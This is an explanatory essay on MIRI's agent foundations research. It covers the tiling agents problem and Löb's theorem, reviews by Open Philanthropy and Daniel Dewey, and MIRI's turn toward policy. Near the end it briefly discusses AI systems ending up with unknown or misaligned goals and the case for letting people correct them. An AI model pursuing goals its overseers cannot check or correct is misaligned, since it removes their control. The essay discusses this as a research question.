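Yudkowsky describes two ways an unbounded solution can be useless. A researcher can simplify away the hard part of the problem, or hide it in a term that nobody knows how to calculate. Such mistakes are easier to miss than mistakes in ordinary software because nobody can run the program.

His example of oversimplification is an AI system considering whether to build a successor. It wants the successor to pursue the same goals and pass them on to its own successors. MIRI calls this the *tiling agents* problem, because each agent has to fit the next as one tile fits another.

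An agent with unlimited computing power could evaluate a successor by simulating it exactly and approving it if the results are good. But an agent can fully simulate only agents smaller than itself, so each generation would have to be smaller than the last, while the main reason to build a successor is to have a more capable one. The simulation also avoids the interesting problem of how to judge a successor without knowing its every action. Deep Blue's designers, for example, could not predict its moves, but they had good reasons to expect strong ones.

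Yudkowsky's remedy is to state what the easy solution left out and make it a new requirement. Here, the agent must be able to approve a successor without predicting exactly what it will do. One way to attempt this is with proofs. Suppose the agent and its successor both act only when they can prove, in the same formal system of logic, that an action is safe. The agent might then reason like this:

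1. The successor will do something only if it has proved that the action is safe.
2. Whatever this system proves is true.
3. The successor's actions will therefore be safe.

The agent cannot prove the second step. According to Löb's theorem, if a sufficiently strong system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. A system that proved this implication for every statement P would therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. The agent can safely trust only a successor that uses a weaker system, so this method also makes each generation weaker in one respect.

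Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar wrote software that builds a tower of such systems. An agent with 100 levels of trust can approve a successor with 99, which can approve one with 98, and so on until the levels run out. A reviewer quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) thought this was the first general-purpose system of its kind and that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But nobody had yet used it to check a real program that rewrites itself.

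Another reviewer pointed out that anyone who wanted agents like these could start with enough levels. Soares agreed that this would help, but he did not plan to run the agents. He saw the limit on self-trust as a symptom of a gap in the theory of reasoning and hoped that studying the limit would reveal the cause.

The proofs may have created the problem. A person trusts their own future judgement without proving it reliable, because it has mostly been reliable before. One of Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought AI systems that used similar evidence would probably not run into the difficulty. Soares mostly agreed, and wanted to turn the intuition into mathematics. Yudkowsky also accepts that using logic may cause the obstacle, but says anyone who thinks probability removes it should show how. People worked on the problem on paper for about nine years before trying to demonstrate any of it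 in code.

The other mistake, hiding the hard part in an undefined term, is easy to make with AIXI. AIXI's formula can't represent the possibility of the agent dropping an anvil on its own head. A researcher might try to repair it by writing the value of an action a as

V(a) = E(a) + R(a),

where E(a) is the reward that AIXI's formula would predict and R(a) is the value of everything the action does to the agent's own hardware and reasoning. This looks complete, but nobody has a procedure for computing R(a), so nobody can write the program. It is the same error as writing G(m) for the ideal goodness of a chess move. Yudkowsky suggests being suspicious if a paper on a hard problem was very easy to write.

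### The reviews of 2016

In 2016, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, reviewed MIRI's *agent foundations* work, which was MIRI's main theoretical research and included the work on successors and on assigning probabilities to unproven statements. Four technical advisers (Amodei, Steinhardt, Paul Christiano and Christopher Olah) and eight outside academics reviewed five recent results that MIRI chose, though not everyone saw every paper. Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

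Open Philanthropy found that reviewers considered most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", with Fallenstein and Kumar's paper as the main exception. Its impression was that the reviewed output was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

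Some of the objections concerned running time. A reviewer pointed out that one paper's method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements has a running time that grows doubly exponentially, for example as 2^(2ⁿ). That is about 4 billion steps when n is 5 and more than 10³⁰⁸ when n is 10. Soares replied that the older ideal methods were not computable at all, so he saw this as progress. His reply makes sense if the aim is theory, but it doesn't make the method any more practical to run.

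Another complaint was that the guarantees apply only in the limit. One adviser noted that a system could meet the paper's standard and still be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake after enough further computing. For safety, the adviser wanted to know whether a particular system behaves reasonably within the time it has.

The adviser's example of more useful research was a correction to *Q-learning*, a method that estimates the value of each available action and picks the highest. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The higher estimate is −1 a quarter of the time, when both are −1, and +1 otherwise, so it averages +0.5. The method therefore overestimates, on average, the value of the action it picks. *Double Q-learning* uses one set of estimates to choose the action and a separate set to value it, which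 brings the average back to 0 in this example. Researchers found this improvement by studying a method that people used in practice. Soares agreed that such research was valuable, but he expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI's help.

Several reviewers expected real AI systems to reason by heuristics instead of formal proofs. Soares answered that heuristics that approximate something unworkable will probably not work well either. This reply is weak in the case of self-trust, because people reason by heuristics and, as Soares acknowledged, more or less manage to trust themselves.

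He and the advisers agreed on more than the verdict suggests. Neither side expected people to have a deep theoretical understanding of the first AI systems that were smarter than humans. Soares thought that most of the disagreement came from two other questions:

- How hard is it to align such a system without that understanding? He thought it was much harder than the advisers did.
- Can basic research change which type of AI comes first? He was more optimistic about this than they were.

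Events since then have not settled the first question, but they have favoured the advisers on the second, because the leading systems of 2026 were built with deep learning.

The reviews are weaker evidence about the quality of the research than they appear. Before they were carried out, Soares predicted a 60% chance that outside reviewers would be lukewarm about the paper on probabilities, a 20% chance that they would like it and a 20% chance that they would dislike it. MIRI had also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that was true, a lukewarm review was about equally likely either way and should hardly change anyone's opinion of the research. But a funder would then have had almost no independent way to tell whether the research was going well. Also, no outside academic assessed the market-based theory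 of logical induction, which MIRI considered its most impressive recent result and had not yet written up.

### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Dewey published a longer assessment of the same research. He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and similar theories were unsatisfactory, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if they had no convincing account of why it was safe. But he doubted that MIRI's theory would provide one.

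His main reason was that he had found no case in which a complete theory of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this much weaker support than MIRI's argument needed. He also thought that developers might have to approximate an ideal method so heavily that it lost the properties that made it attractive. For example, someone might describe a neural network as an approximation of Solomonoff induction without learning anything about how the network could fail.

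Soares responded that AIXI was a poor test because it mostly combined ideas that AI researchers already used. He preferred examples such as probability theory and Shannon's work on chess. Nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner, but probability theory helps researchers design learning methods and see when they will fail. In the earlier LessWrong discussion, he had also cited Judea Pearl's work. Early expert systems used large collections of improvised rules, and Pearl's graphical models replaced some of these with a general method based on probability. Cannell objected that this happened in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that improvised systems dominated elsewhere until neural networks replaced them.

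Theory that starts from an ideal case has helped practical AI most when people could shorten the ideal method and still get good results. In chess, for example, a minimax search that stops after a limited number of moves still plays reasonably well. Today's language models, however, did not come from a comparable shortened version of Solomonoff induction.

Dewey thought that training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of was more promising. He relied on Christiano's argument that such a system would not need to understand human wishes perfectly. Even a vague idea of what people want is enough to know that they don't want to be killed or manipulated, and would like to be asked when the system is unsure. A system with roughly the right idea would therefore let people correct it, and its understanding would improve. Christiano compared this to landing anywhere inside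 a large crater and then moving towards the centre.

He estimated about a 20% chance that MIRI's theory would significantly help people build safe AI, if it reached maturity and researchers did little other alignment work. He lowered this to about 10% to account for other research that might make the theory unnecessary. He called both figures tentative. He still wanted some funding for the theory to continue, because few others would pay for it and he thought a 10% chance of significant help was worth having.

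In his reply, Soares compared designing an AI system to designing the programming language C. In the early 1970s, C's designers chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This seemed a small decision, but programs that handle such text carelessly have been a major source of security flaws ever since. Soares feared that similar choices early in the design of an AI system could make it very hard to align later. He did not expect most mistakes to be catastrophic, though, and thought it more likely that a careful team would see that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it.

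Dewey was right that training on human examples and judgements would apply to early advanced AI, since language model assistants depend on it. Soares disputed whether it would be enough for much more capable systems, and Dewey acknowledged that some failures might not appear until a system had a wide range of powerful abilities.

### How MIRI changed course

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but in 2016 it gave $500,000, which MIRI (2016) called its largest grant so far. In 2017 a leading machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy gave another $3.75 million over three years, although its advisers on balance remained sceptical. It added about $2.65 million in 2019, and its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) records a further $7.7 million. Open Philanthropy said both times that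 it saw the basic arguments for and against much as before, so the larger sums don't mean that the theory had persuaded it.

By then MIRI was relying less on the theory. In May 2016 it had announced a second research agenda, on the safety of systems descended from existing machine learning. In 2018 it described newer projects whose results it would keep private by default, and in 2020 it said these had largely failed. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year.

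Yudkowsky and Soares still believe that people need to understand what they are building. In a 2025 book, they argue that companies grow AI systems instead of designing them, so nobody can be sure what goals the systems end up with. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligent AI. The argument for starting with an unlimited computer depended on theorists having time to turn a solution in principle into a practical method. Yudkowsky and Soares, its two best-known advocates, no longer expect theorists to have that time unless development stops.

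Amodei, who had questioned MIRI's approach in 2013, also argued in 2025 that researchers urgently needed to understand how AI models work, but he wanted them to examine the insides of trained networks rather than work out an ideal design first. Some theorists still work on questions close to the diamond problem. In 2025 John Wentworth and David Lorell gave mathematical conditions under which a concept in one model of the world is guaranteed to be translatable into another model that makes the same predictions. Such a result could help explain how a goal about carbon atoms might survive a change in physics. It doesn't show how to find the concept of those atoms in a particular network, or how to give the network a goal involving them.
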